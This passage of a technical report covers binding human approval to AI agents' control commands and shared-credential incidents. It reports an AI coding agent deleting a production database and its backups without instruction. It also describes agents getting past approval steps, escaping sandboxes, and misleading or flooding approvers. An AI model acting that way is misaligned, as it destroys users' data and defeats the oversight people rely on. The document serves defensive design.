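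Matching approval requirements to risk reserves a person's attention for actions that could do real damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks entirely. The number of requests could be small, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions taken through its API were irreversible. However, Claude made those classifications, and a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it. AWS recommends deciding in advance what happens if nobody answers an approval request, which for a risky action usually means blocking it.

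When operators approve a plan, they make one larger decision before work starts. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running agents on particle accelerators, produces a complete plan that operators can approve, edit or reject before anything in the machine changes. NIST mentions similar "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. People seem to engage more with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of individual requests. Some plan rejections, though, may mean only that the user preferred another approach.

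A plan leaves out detail, however. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a plan at a high level can't catch a wrong value in a later command. Agents also don't always keep to the plan. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each review one plan in a coding agent's ordinary plan mode and another in a tool that listed the agent's assumptions and attached checks to each phase. Agents then carried out all 32 plans. They kept 11 of the 18 assessable commitments that developers had added to the ordinary plans, and 31 of 33 with the structured tool. The numbers are small, and the commitments differed between the two groups. Review and revision also took longer with the structured tool, averaging 18 minutes instead of 8.

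A company can make a plan more binding by having the control system enforce the plan's limits as a temporary rule. If, at 03:02, deploy-agent-14 had shown Maria a plan to update 10 servers at a time and later 50, she could have removed the increase to 50. The control system would then have refused rollout-3's request eighteen minutes later.

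## What shared and service credentials have cost in practice

Hardly anyone defends shared accounts like "ops-admin" in principle, but replacing them costs money. A company has to create individual accounts, hand out security keys, and change old scripts and dashboards so that they pass on a person's name. How much of this is worth doing depends partly on how much harm has come from commands that nobody could tie to a person.

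A shared or service credential can let in someone who should no longer have access, and it can prevent investigators from finding out who acted. The published cases mostly involve unwanted access. The only one in which it is still unclear whether a command came from inside or outside the organisation happened at a water plant in Florida.

### Two water plants

The clearest case comes from outside AI. The Post Rock Rural Water District in Kansas supplies about 1,500 customers, according to the local television station KSHB 41. In January 2018 it hired a man whose duties included monitoring its plant after hours through a remote login. He resigned a year later. On 27 March 2019 someone used the remote login to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters. Investigators traced the intrusion to the former employee's phone and established that he had it with him at the time (U.S. Attorney's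 Office, District of Kansas, 2021, *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering*). He told them he had been drunk and remembered nothing of that night. In October 2021 he pleaded guilty to tampering with a public water system and recklessly damaging a protected computer.

The former employee still had access about two months after leaving because the plant's staff shared credentials. WaterISAC's *Insider Threat* (2021), a notice from a group that shares security information among water utilities, describes a shared account for remote access and a shared pass code for the plant's software. The district evidently hadn't changed either after he left. The operator on duty that night found the plant shut down and his own remote access cut off, and had to drive there.

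With personal accounts, the district could have disabled the man's login in January without disturbing anyone else, and he would probably have been locked out in March. But an employer that forgets to change a pass code may also forget to close an account. A personal login would have mattered less to the investigation, since investigators identified him through the phone anyway. It might have given them a suspect's name the next morning, but if he had used a colleague's password, the name would have been wrong and they would still have needed the phone evidence.

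In February 2021 a command sent through the control software at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the dose setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical also known as lye. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, reported in its alert *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* that staff noticed immediately and corrected the setting before the software raised an alarm, so treatment continued as normal. CISA blamed "unidentified actors" who had probably exploited weaknesses such as poor password security and an outdated operating system. It thought they might have come in through desktop-sharing software. Massachusetts officials told their own water suppliers that at the Oldsmar plant "all computers shared the same password for remote access", according to Industrial Cyber's *Government agencies analyze Oldsmar water plant hack*.

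Officials later disputed whether there had been an intruder. In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager said that an employee had probably changed the setting by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. If the former manager is right, the shared password played no part in one of the best-known reported attacks on an American water plant.

The case is therefore poor evidence that shared passwords let attackers in. It is somewhat better evidence that shared passwords make events hard to reconstruct, although the password may not be why the FBI couldn't reach a conclusion. Personal accounts would have shown which employee's login was used, and investigators could have started with that person. But an outsider who took over a screen the employee had left logged in would have appeared under the same name. A reliable record of whether the command came from the control room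 or a remote connection would have been at least as useful, and a plant can keep one without personal accounts.

### The Okta service account

In 2023 an intruder broke into the customer support system of Okta, a company that sells identity provider software, using the password of a service account, which is an account for a program. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's chief security officer (Bradbury, 2023), reports that the account could view and update customers' support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely obtained them by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device.

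From 28 September to 17 October the intruder had access to files from 134 Okta customers, less than 1% of the total. Some files were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in. The intruder used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Bradbury wrote in a later update, *October Customer Support Security Incident*, that the intruder had also downloaded a report containing names and email addresses.

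Okta was slow to find the compromised service account. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. A second customer, BeyondTrust, reported trouble on 2 October. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they searched for files opened from within a support case. The intruder had gone directly to the list of files, which the system logged as a different type of event. BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious network address on 13 October, and Okta had identified the service account three days later. It disabled the account the next day, then discovered that its logs were missing the intruder's final hours of access.

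A person's name in those logs would not have shortened the search, because the investigators were looking at the wrong events. They eventually traced the password to the employee whose profile held it, but that employee hadn't downloaded the files. If the support system had accepted only people with hardware keys, the saved password would have been useless to the intruder. But the program that used the account still needed a way to log in, so the realistic alternative was a workload identity with short-lived credentials that nobody could save in a browser.

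The intruder also misused personal accounts in the same attack. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, was one of the five customers. It found that the intruder had taken a session token from a support ticket created by a Cloudflare employee and had compromised two employees' accounts on Okta's platform. Logs of those sessions would have shown the names of employees who had done nothing wrong, and attaching a name to a session doesn't limit its use once it is stolen. Okta responded by offering customers a feature that does limit it, by making administrators log in again when their network location changes.

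### The credentials Cloudflare forgot

Cloudflare detected that intrusion more than a day before Okta notified it, and set about replacing every leaked credential. It missed one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because its staff believed nobody was using them. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, an intruder began testing the four credentials on 14 November and had entered the company's internal wiki and bug tracker by the next day.

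One of the service accounts belonged to Smartsheet, an outside application, and had administrator rights over the bug tracker. On 16 November the intruder used it to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a way back in if Cloudflare closed the service account. A check only for personal-looking usernames would have missed the new account. The check has to compare usernames with the identity provider or personnel records, where the invented employee would be missing.

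The intruder went on to view 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server inside the company. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the copies had left its network but assumed they had. On 23 November, the intruder added the Smartsheet service account to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Cloudflare's security staff didn't know who was using the account, but they disabled it 35 minutes after the alert and found the invented employee 48 minutes after that.

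Prince and colleagues report that no customer data or systems were affected, which they credit to access controls, firewall rules and the hardware security keys that Cloudflare's staff have to use. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and wiped and restarted every machine in its global network. The intruder had also tried and failed to reach a new data centre in Brazil, so Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers, who found nothing, and replaced it anyway. The most urgent phase occupied much of the technical staff until 5 January. Cloudflare suspected a foreign government and chose to be thorough, so most of this work was done as a precaution and because it was unsure where the intruder had been, and comparatively little was done to repair damage.

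Requiring people to log in as themselves would not have replaced these four credentials, since they were meant for software. Assigning each one an owner might have helped, because the owner of the Smartsheet connection could have told the security team in October that it was still in use. Credentials that expired after a few hours would have been safer still, because they would have stopped working long before 14 November even if everyone had forgotten them.

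### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it was a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it deleted the attached backups at the same time.

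Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent used a long-lived API token with access to everything in the customer's account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Crane says the token was created for routine work on web addresses, which needed far less access. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that its set-up process didn't make clear which one to choose.

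The loss looked severe at first because the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. Railway then retrieved the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway has since changed its system so that customers can reverse any such deletion within 48 hours. The harm was therefore an interruption, though a bad one for rental firms that couldn't see their bookings.

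Crane knew which agent had acted because his company was running it. An investigator with only a record of the token could have traced the request to the customer's account but no further, because Railway's software handled it exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script. In a company with fifty engineers and as many agents, finding out who or what had sent the request could have taken days of asking around.

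Requiring a fresh login before the deletion would probably have prevented it, since the agent held a token and not a person's security key. Somebody at PocketOS would have had to approve deleting the production database, and even a tired engineer might have refused. But a token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion without a login, and the 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. The main fault, as in Amazon's Kiro outage, was a credential that permitted too much.

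### How often agents share credentials

In three recent surveys, organisations described how their agents log in. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran two of them. Companies that sell related products paid for all three.

| When | Who answered | Who paid | How agents log in | Tracing agents' actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | Strata, which sells identity software | 44% use or plan to use fixed API keys; 35% use shared service accounts | 28% can reliably trace them to a human or system in all environments |
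| January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | 43% use shared or generic service accounts; 31% let agents act under a person's identity | 69% agree that they can trace them to the context or initiator |
| 2026 | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | Postman, which sells tools for building APIs | About 30% let agents use the same credentials as any other program | No figure reported |

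The first row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), except the shared-account figure, which Strata Identity published separately. The second row comes from Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), and the third from Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026).

The surveys count organisations rather than agents. Respondents to the January survey could choose several answers, so the percentages for the four kinds of identity add up to 162. An organisation with one agent on a shared account and fifty agents with their own identities would appear among the 43%, and possibly also among the 36% that give agents dedicated identities.

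The two figures for tracing, 28% and 69%, come from different questions. The 28% counts only respondents who reported reliable tracing across all environments. The 69% counts everyone who agreed with a statement, including the 44% who agreed "somewhat". The 25% who agreed strongly are close to the 28% in the earlier survey.

More importantly, neither figure shows how often companies can trace an agent's action to a person. A company whose logs never traced an action beyond "dashboard-svc" could truthfully claim to trace every action to "a human or system". Strata Identity's own summary describes the same 28% as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", a much stronger claim. The share of organisations that could name the person behind an agent's control action is unknown and could well be below 28%.

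The best-publicised figure, from the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), is that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Baron's report explains that 32% said they could tell them apart "very clearly". The 68% are all the others, including any that chose a more modest answer, so this figure needs similar care.

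Strata and Aembit helped write the questionnaires for the surveys they paid for, and both sell products to fix the problems those surveys found. The samples weren't random, and even random samples of this size would have a margin of error of about six points either way. Still, three surveys with different wording and respondents put the use of shared credentials between about 30% and 43%, which makes the figures somewhat more credible. The practice is clearly common, but none of the surveys shows whether it is becoming more so.

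Other survey answers suggest that Cloudflare's mistake would be easy to repeat. In Baron's survey, 33% of respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. Pogorelec reports that only 9% of the companies in Postman's survey had a process for retiring an agent, and fewer than a quarter kept a list of the agents they ran, without which a company can't know which credentials are still in use.

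### What the cases can and cannot prove

NIST writes that the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens have been "the root cause of numerous, substantial security incidents". NIST doesn't list them or estimate their cost, but the Okta, Cloudflare and PocketOS incidents all fit the description. These incidents support using credentials that expire and grant limited access, which is a different reform from requiring a named person behind each command, even though the same companies often sell both. Kansas is the only one of the five cases in which ordinary use of personal accounts would probably have prevented the harm by itself.

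Most of the cases also provide little evidence about control actions. At Okta and Cloudflare, the intruders mainly read and copied files. The Kansas shutdown is much closer to someone resuming Maria's fleet with an old password, but a water plant can't then make thousands of decisions on its own, as a fleet of agents can. Misusing a control action on a large group of agents could do more damage than any of these incidents, but we don't yet have a well-documented example to estimate how much.

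Personal accounts can also be stolen. Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, reported Okta's estimate that 6% of its customers, more than 1,000 organisations, had administrator accounts that required only a password. A thief can use such an account as easily as "ops-admin", and the thief's actions will be logged under the owner's name. An attacker who forges the identity provider's tokens can also act under someone else's name. A company that replaces one shared password with eleven personal ones, and does nothing else, gives attackers eleven passwords to guess or steal.

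The choice of cases also distorts the picture. These five became public because prosecutors brought charges, companies published reports, government agencies issued warnings or a founder's post spread widely. Nobody reports the many times a team shares a login and nothing goes wrong, so a collection of incidents makes sharing look more dangerous than it is. The collection also leaves out some harm, because prosecutors can charge only someone they can identify. When a shared login hides the culprit, there is no defendant and perhaps no public record. The Kansas case reached court because the login failed to hide who was responsible.

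Shared credentials are so common that they would turn up in many incidents even if they were harmless. Suppose a share *p* of organisations use them, and those organisations suffer a share *q* of all incidents. Their risk relative to everyone else's is (*q* / *p*) ÷ ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)). If *p* is 43%, as in Baron's survey, and *q* is also 43%, the ratio is 1 and sharing makes no difference. If *q* is 60%, organisations that share credentials have about twice the risk of the others. If *q* is 75%, they have about four times the risk. The surveys give a rough value for *p*, but neither the surveys nor the incident reports give one for *q*.

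Even a reliable ratio would not prove that sharing causes the incidents, because an organisation that shares passwords may neglect other things too. By CISA's account, Oldsmar's plant was also running an outdated operating system. In Postman's results, however, the companies more likely to share credentials were better run in some ways. Among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't work this way at all. The first group was also better at listing its agents and assigning owners to them, but it ran many more agents. In a simple comparison, sharing could therefore appear to cause incidents that came from having more agents, or its effect could be hidden because the companies that share are better run in other respects. Postman's researchers caution that their figures show correlation,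 not cause.

### Data that would settle the question

Incident reports would be far more useful if they all recorded the type of credential behind the harmful command, whether investigators identified a person, how long that took, and whether the credential should already have stopped working. Researchers would also need to know how many accounts of each type were in use where nothing went wrong. Insurers and regulators could collect both kinds of information, since they hear from organisations that never publish anything.

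A controlled comparison would be better evidence. A large company that already planned to replace its shared accounts could choose at random which teams switched first and compare them with the teams still waiting. But serious incidents are too rare for this to work quickly. Suppose 2% of organisations with shared accounts have a serious incident in a year, and personal accounts would halve that rate. An experiment would need about 2,300 organisations in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These rates are invented, but realistic ones would probably cause a similar problem.

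Attribution is much easier to study, because a company can stage the event. Someone with permission could pause an idle test fleet from a shared or personal account, and investigators who hadn't been told who did it would try to identify the person from the records. If they succeeded in 60% of drills with shared accounts and 90% with personal ones, about 30 drills each would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Volunteers have no reason to lie or cover their tracks, so the results would apply better to honest mistakes than to sabotage.

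A company can check for the weakness that mattered most in Kansas without running an experiment. It can list everyone who left in the past year, find which shared passwords and keys each of them knew, and count how many still work.

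## Can a system tell a person's approval from an agent's?

An agent on Maria's laptop that operates her browser can send a resume command that looks like hers, even if her company removes "ops-admin", gives every operator a passkey and refuses control actions from service accounts.

A system can tell an operator's approval from an agent's if the operator gives it on a separate device that the agent can't control, and if that device shows the operator the command before signing it. The signature is then good evidence that whoever held the device approved that command. It is weaker evidence that this person was the operator, and no evidence that they understood the command.

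### When every message passes through the laptop

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) study "inalienable" approval steps, which an agent cannot complete in a person's place. In their experiments, agents built on several widely used models got past approval steps of kinds already in use. They then prove what a system needs in order to prevent this.

Their model has up to four parties. The person is Maria. The computer is her laptop, which the agent controls completely. The service, here the fleet's control system, decides whether to accept a command, and they assume it is honest. The trusted entity, usually a separate device, is outside the agent's control and can keep a secret and sign messages.

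A useful protocol must be complete, meaning that the service accepts a command if Maria approves it and nobody interferes. It must also be approval-binding. For a command *m*, a proof of approval *π* and the key *vk* that the service recorded when Maria enrolled, this means:

Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1 only if Approved(*m*) = 1

Approved(*m*) = 1 means that the person received a request for exactly *m* and agreed to it. Under this definition, the agent may send Maria any number of requests and may determine which ones she agrees to. Approval-binding therefore protects against forged approvals but not against an agent that persuades her.

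Without a trusted entity, every message between Maria and the control system passes through her laptop. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can then be both complete and approval-binding:

1. A protocol has to specify how Maria responds to each message, for example by typing back a code. The agent runs a copy of those instructions on the laptop.
2. When the control system sends something for Maria, the agent gives it to the copy and returns the copy's answer.
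3. When a request for approval arrives, the agent makes the copy approve it.
4. The control system receives exactly what it would have received from Maria. Because the protocol is complete, it accepts the command.
5. Maria never saw the request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

More complicated instructions don't help. The proof would still hold if Maria could do cryptography in her head, because the agent has access to everything she receives.

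The proof assumes that Maria and the control system begin with no shared secret and that the agent is already present when she enrols. Real operators usually already have a password, but once Maria types it on the laptop, the agent has it too. A security key that she enrolled earlier could serve as the trusted entity, because it is a separate device.

The agent's complete control of the laptop is also a worst case. If a sandbox reliably kept the agent away from Maria's browser, her ordinary login would be enough to separate her commands from the agent's. Breckenridge and colleagues chose the worst case because agents have escaped sandboxes before and are gaining more access to people's devices. A company might reasonably rely on a sandbox for routine work, but not for commands that loosen the agent's limits.

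### What a trusted device has to do

Adding a device helps only if the agent can't impersonate Maria to the device or the device to the control system. Write *private*(X→Y) if the agent can't read what X sends to Y, and *genuine*(X→Y) if the agent can't forge or alter it. With P for the person, D for the device and S for the service, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if:

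[*private*(D→P) or *genuine*(P→D)] and [*private*(S→D) or *genuine*(D→S)]

The first bracket concerns Maria and her device. A private screen satisfies it, because the device can show the command with a random code and sign only if Maria types that code back. The agent can't see the code, so it can't enter it for her. An input that software can't operate, such as a keypad on which Maria types the command, also satisfies it.

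Besides a physical button, the device needs a screen on which the agent can't display a false request. A button press shows only that Maria agreed to something, and the laptop could have shown her a different command from the one she was approving if the agent had changed what it displayed.

The second bracket concerns the device and the control system. Usually the device creates a pair of keys and sends the control system the public one in a way that lets the system verify its source. The control system could instead send the device a secret that the agent can't read, which the device would use to authenticate its key.

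The agent can still block or delay messages, even if both conditions hold. Approval-binding stops the control system from accepting a false approval, but it doesn't guarantee that Maria's real command will arrive.

### Attested keys and two levels of protection

A control system that receives a new public key over the internet can't tell whether the key came from Maria's device or from the agent. Attestation solves this by having the device sign a statement confirming that it created the key and specifying whether the key can leave the device. The device's maker vouches for the device, and the control system checks the statement against the maker's published certificate.

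If Maria can export her key, the system relies on her to be honest and keep it to herself. She could get tired of being interrupted, copy the key to the laptop and let the agent approve its own requests. She might also do this so that she could blame the agent later.

Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the guarantee. The weak version holds if the person behaves honestly, and it needs only an attested key, even an exportable one. The strong version also holds against a person who tries to hand approval to the agent, so it requires an attested key that nobody can extract or let the agent use. With the strong version, Maria could still approve something harmful, but she couldn't plausibly claim the agent had forged her approval.

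Few existing products meet either standard. This table gives some of the classifications by Breckenridge and colleagues:

| Device | Display and input | Key | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger hardware wallet running their app | Its own screen, with buttons or a touchscreen | Attested and not extractable | Strong |
| Phone running their app | Phone screen, with a fingerprint or face scan | Attested and not extractable | Strong |
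| Bank card reader with a keypad | Its own screen and keypad | Issued by the bank, but the customer can give an agent use of the card | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | Touch only | Attested and not extractable | Neither |
| Push-approval app | Phone screen, with a biometric scan at best | No attestation reaches the service | Neither |
| Code sent by text message or email | Nothing the agent can't read or imitate | None | Neither |

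Maria's own security key is inadequate for approving actions because it has no screen. When she touches it, she has to rely on the laptop to show her what she is approving. The device is still excellent for logging in, and its private key never leaves it.

### The Countersign prototype

Breckenridge and colleagues built an app called Countersign to show that ordinary phones can meet the conditions. At enrolment, the app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the public half to the service with an attestation. For each approval, it displays the command, waits for a fingerprint or face scan, and signs the exact text on the screen. The core of the service took about 1,000 lines of code and each app about 150. The prototype worked on an Android phone, an iPhone and a Ledger hardware wallet, a device people normally use to protect cryptocurrency.

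On Android, the attestation shows that secure hardware holds the key, that the genuine app created it and that every use requires a biometric scan. With each approval, the app also obtains a new statement from Google confirming that neither the app nor the operating system has been modified.

The weakest part is the connection between Maria's scan and the text on her screen. The secure hardware can register that a scan succeeded, but not what she was reading, so the connection depends on the app and the operating system. Android once had a feature in which protected hardware displayed the request, but it is now deprecated because few developers adopted it and it was expensive to maintain.

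Using an iPhone requires more trust because Apple's attestation doesn't show whether someone has removed the operating system's protections, and the service has to rely on the app to report that the key requires a biometric scan. The Ledger version doesn't rely on a phone's operating system, but operators have to carry another device.

Countersign deliberately has no way to recover a lost key, because a backup could leave the device. If Maria loses her phone, she has to enrol a new phone, which exposes the company to the same help-desk fraud as a lost passkey does.

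### Whose device it is

The theorem shows that a person approved the command but not which person, because its model contains only one person and one device. Breckenridge and colleagues state that a real service must also establish whose device it enrolled, and they treat this link between person and device as an assumption about the set-up.

A company that wants a named operator behind each control action relies heavily on this assumption. If Daniel, the trainee, enrolled his phone under Maria's name, his signatures would be valid and a real person would have given each approval, but the log would wrongly record every one as Maria's.

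Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling the device from a session that Maria authenticated before the agent gained control of her computer, or having the device collect biometric data and share it with the service. The first is hard to verify afterwards, and the second raises privacy concerns. A company with a few dozen operators could instead enrol their phones in person and check their identity documents.

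### What a passkey signs

Most companies will start from the passkeys they already have. Passkeys are based on *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard usually called WebAuthn, from W3C, the web's main standards body.

Before Maria can log in, she registers her security key with the identity provider. The security key creates a pair of keys for that site only, keeps the private one and sends the public one. It may add an attestation showing its make and model. Her login at 22:05 then works as follows:

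1. The identity provider sends a challenge, a string of random bytes that it will use only once.
2. The browser puts the challenge and the site's address into a short record, called the client data, and sends a hash of it to the security key. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes.
3. Maria enters her PIN and touches the key. The touch sets a "user present" flag, and the PIN sets a "user verified" flag.
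4. The security key combines these flags with a hash of the site's domain and a counter, and signs the result together with the hash of the client data.
5. The provider checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge, address and flags are the ones it expects. A counter that has failed to increase may mean that someone has cloned the key.

In symbols, where ‖ means joining two strings:

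signature = Sign(*private key*, *authenticator data* ‖ SHA-256(*client data*))

That formula doesn't include the resume command. The command didn't exist at 22:05, and the signature covers only a random login challenge. Step-up authentication requires a new signature closer to the time of the command, but that signature also covers only a random challenge. If the agent can send commands from Maria's session, a fresh login doesn't show that she approved the command that follows it.

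W3C explains that the user verification flag indicates that the same user unlocked the key each time, but doesn't identify that user to the site. The "user" may even be several people if they share a PIN or have all added their fingerprints to one device.

Synced passkeys also weaken the link between a signature and a device. A phone or password manager can copy them to the owner's other devices, often through a cloud account. This helps if Maria loses her phone, but a signature then shows only that one of the devices with a copy was used. If the agent's laptop receives a copy, a request sent to her phone no longer depends on a passkey that the laptop lacks.

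The signed data includes two flags. One shows whether a passkey can be backed up (the device that creates the passkey sets this permanently), and the other shows whether a backup currently exists. A control system can use the first flag to refuse synced passkeys for control actions while the company still allows them for email. It should also require attestation, because an unreliable device could set the flag wrongly.

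### Sending the request to a phone

Companies can already send approval requests to a second device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), a standard known as CIBA, lets a program ask the identity provider to contact a user directly. The provider immediately returns a request number and an expiry time, which is two minutes in the standard's example. It then contacts the user's phone, where the user logs in and approves or declines. If the user approves, the program receives a token by checking back, waiting for a notification or having the provider deliver it.

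CIBA suits an agent that works while Maria is away from her desk. Its optional binding message is a short text, such as "W4SCT", that appears on both the phone and the device where the request began. Maria can compare the codes to confirm that both screens concern the same request, but not to learn what the request does. If the agent controls the laptop, it can show her the right code next to a misleading description.

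Some users of the standard put more into the message. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, requires the message and uses it for a readable statement of purpose. But Fernandez and colleagues recommend keeping the message short and in plain characters, so it is poorly suited to a command with eight parameters.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, can carry more detail than ordinary scopes. According to the *AuthZEN RAR Profile* (2024), the extension adds an `authorization_details` field, in which a program can describe the permission it wants as structured data. A request could then specify "raise the limit from 10 to 20 until 06:00" instead of only `fleet:set-limit`.

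Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, documentation from a company that sells login software, describes using a second device to show the user a specific request, such as a payment of $50.00 to a named company. Auth0 also suggests using this to approve deployments to production. The structured details are optional, however, and the notification can arrive by text message or email. If the agent can read those messages and a code in them is enough to approve the request, the second device adds no protection.

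Even at its best, this combination produces a token containing the identity provider's signed statement that Maria approved something. An investigator therefore has to trust the provider's account of what she saw. The control system also has to compare the token's details with the command it receives. If it checks only that Maria approved "a limit change", the agent can choose the new limit.

### What happens between refusal and approval

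A request for approval often follows a refused action. The fleet's rule described earlier forbids updating 50 servers at once within six hours of a failed release, and requires the software to request approval from the on-call operator. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard way to make such a request after a refusal. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced the proposal in June as a working-group draft.

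The main idea is that an approval can change a denial, which McGuinness summarises as "deny, but escalate" in *authorization denied is no longer enough*. When rollout-3 requests a higher limit, the control system checks the request with the company's policy software. The policy software denies it, and adds an expiry time and material that ties any later request to this denial. The control system then submits a request for approval and receives a handle, which it can use to check progress hours later or after a restart. Once Maria approves, the control system has to check with the policy software again.

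That second check is useful because circumstances change. If another release failed while Maria was reading the request, the policy can still block the request after she approves it, because her approval is only one input to the decision.

The draft also protects parts of the request from changes on its way to the approver. It always ties the request to the original subject, action and resource, but it protects other details, which it calls context, only if the policy software explicitly lists them. If a company sent the new limit as context and forgot to list it, the request would still have to be for rollout-3 to change the fleet's limit, but the number could be altered before it reached the approver.

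Under McGuinness's proposal, a completed request doesn't show whether a person approved it, because either a person or an automated system can make the decision. The proposal also leaves the approver's screen out of scope. To use the profile for control actions, a company would have to add its own requirement for a signature from an operator's device.

### Binding the approval to one exact command

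A similar problem arose earlier in payments. European rules for remote payments require the approval code to depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and any change to either invalidates the code.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes software that runs on a separate machine between an agent and the systems it acts on. The software converts each proposed command into a standard record of its effect and uses that record to generate the text the approver reads. It then puts a value that depends on the record's hash into the passkey challenge. The passkey on the approver's phone signs the challenge, and the software runs only the stored record. The agent can add an explanation, but it appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

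Suppose Maria's company adopts a simplified version of this. At 03:19, rollout-3 asks to raise the limit from 10 servers to 20. The control system creates this record:

```
{
  "action": "set-update-limit",
  "fleet": "fleet.example.com",
  "from": 10,
  "to": 20,
  "until": "2026-11-10T06:00Z",
  "requested_by": "rollout-3",
  "request_id": "b7d2",
  "approve_before": "2026-11-10T03:25Z"
}
```

Maria's phone displays:

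```
RAISE UPDATE LIMIT
Fleet:          fleet.example.com
Now:            10 servers at a time
After:          20 servers at a time
Until:          06:00 UTC, 10 November 2026
Requested by:   rollout-3
Request b7d2.   Approve before 03:25 UTC.
```

The control system calculates the record's SHA-256 hash. A real hash has 64 characters, but say that this one begins with 5e90. The control system sends it to the phone as the challenge. Maria reads the text and scans her fingerprint, and the passkey signs client data containing 5e90. The control system then checks two things:

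Verify(*Maria's public key*, *authenticator data* ‖ SHA-256(*client data*), *signature*) = 1

*challenge in the client data* = SHA-256(*record of the command to be run*)

Now suppose the agent changes "to" from 20 to 50. The new record has a different hash, say one beginning with c31a, and Maria never signed it.

| What the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|
| The command for 50 with Maria's signature | Refused: the signed challenge is 5e90, but the command's hash is c31a |
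| The same, with c31a written into the client data | Refused: the client data has changed, so the signature no longer matches |
| The original approval for 20, a second time | Refused: the control system has already used request b7d2 |
| A new request for 50 | Maria's phone displays "50 servers at a time", and she can decline |

Writing the same record with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces would change the hash, so both sides need one fixed way of writing it. Two different records must also never produce the same text. If the phone left out the end time, Maria couldn't distinguish a change that lasts until 06:00 from one that lasts all year. Including the current limit lets the control system refuse the change if the limit is no longer 10 when the approval arrives.

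Kodathala and colleagues used a proof-checking tool to verify that, under stated assumptions, an approval covers only one command and works only once. They also compared two ways of describing a request to the approver: text generated by trusted software and descriptions written by the agent. With a simulated approver who checks the request against the original task, 54% of attacks succeeded when the agent's descriptions were misleading, compared with 3% when the approver saw the trusted text. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the trusted text raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

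None of these approvers was a person, so the results don't predict how often Maria would notice a problem. They do support generating the text from the command, since an approver can't object to something the screen leaves out. Flooding the simulated human approver with requests still succeeded about half the time.

The second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. This finding is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the prompt is safe only while the agent doesn't control the machine, and the proof applies once it does.

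A more important difference between the two papers is in their assumptions about the phone. A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so what Maria sees depends on the page or app that shows her the text. Kodathala and colleagues assume that her phone is trustworthy. Breckenridge and colleagues require evidence, so Countersign has its own app and checks the operating system. Kodathala's design is easier to adopt because it works with ordinary passkeys, but Countersign is safer for operators who let agents run on their phones too.

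### Approved in advance or approved now

Signing each command on a phone is practical for control actions but not for routine deployments. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes one record format for both permission given in advance and approval of a single action.

In this design, the agent has its own keys in secure hardware. A separate program, the authenticator, controls them, so the language model never holds them. Maria first uses her passkey to sign a mandate that specifies which agent may use which services, what it may do there, when the permission ends and which actions need her new approval. As in the example above, the passkey challenge is a hash of the signed text, so existing passkeys would work.

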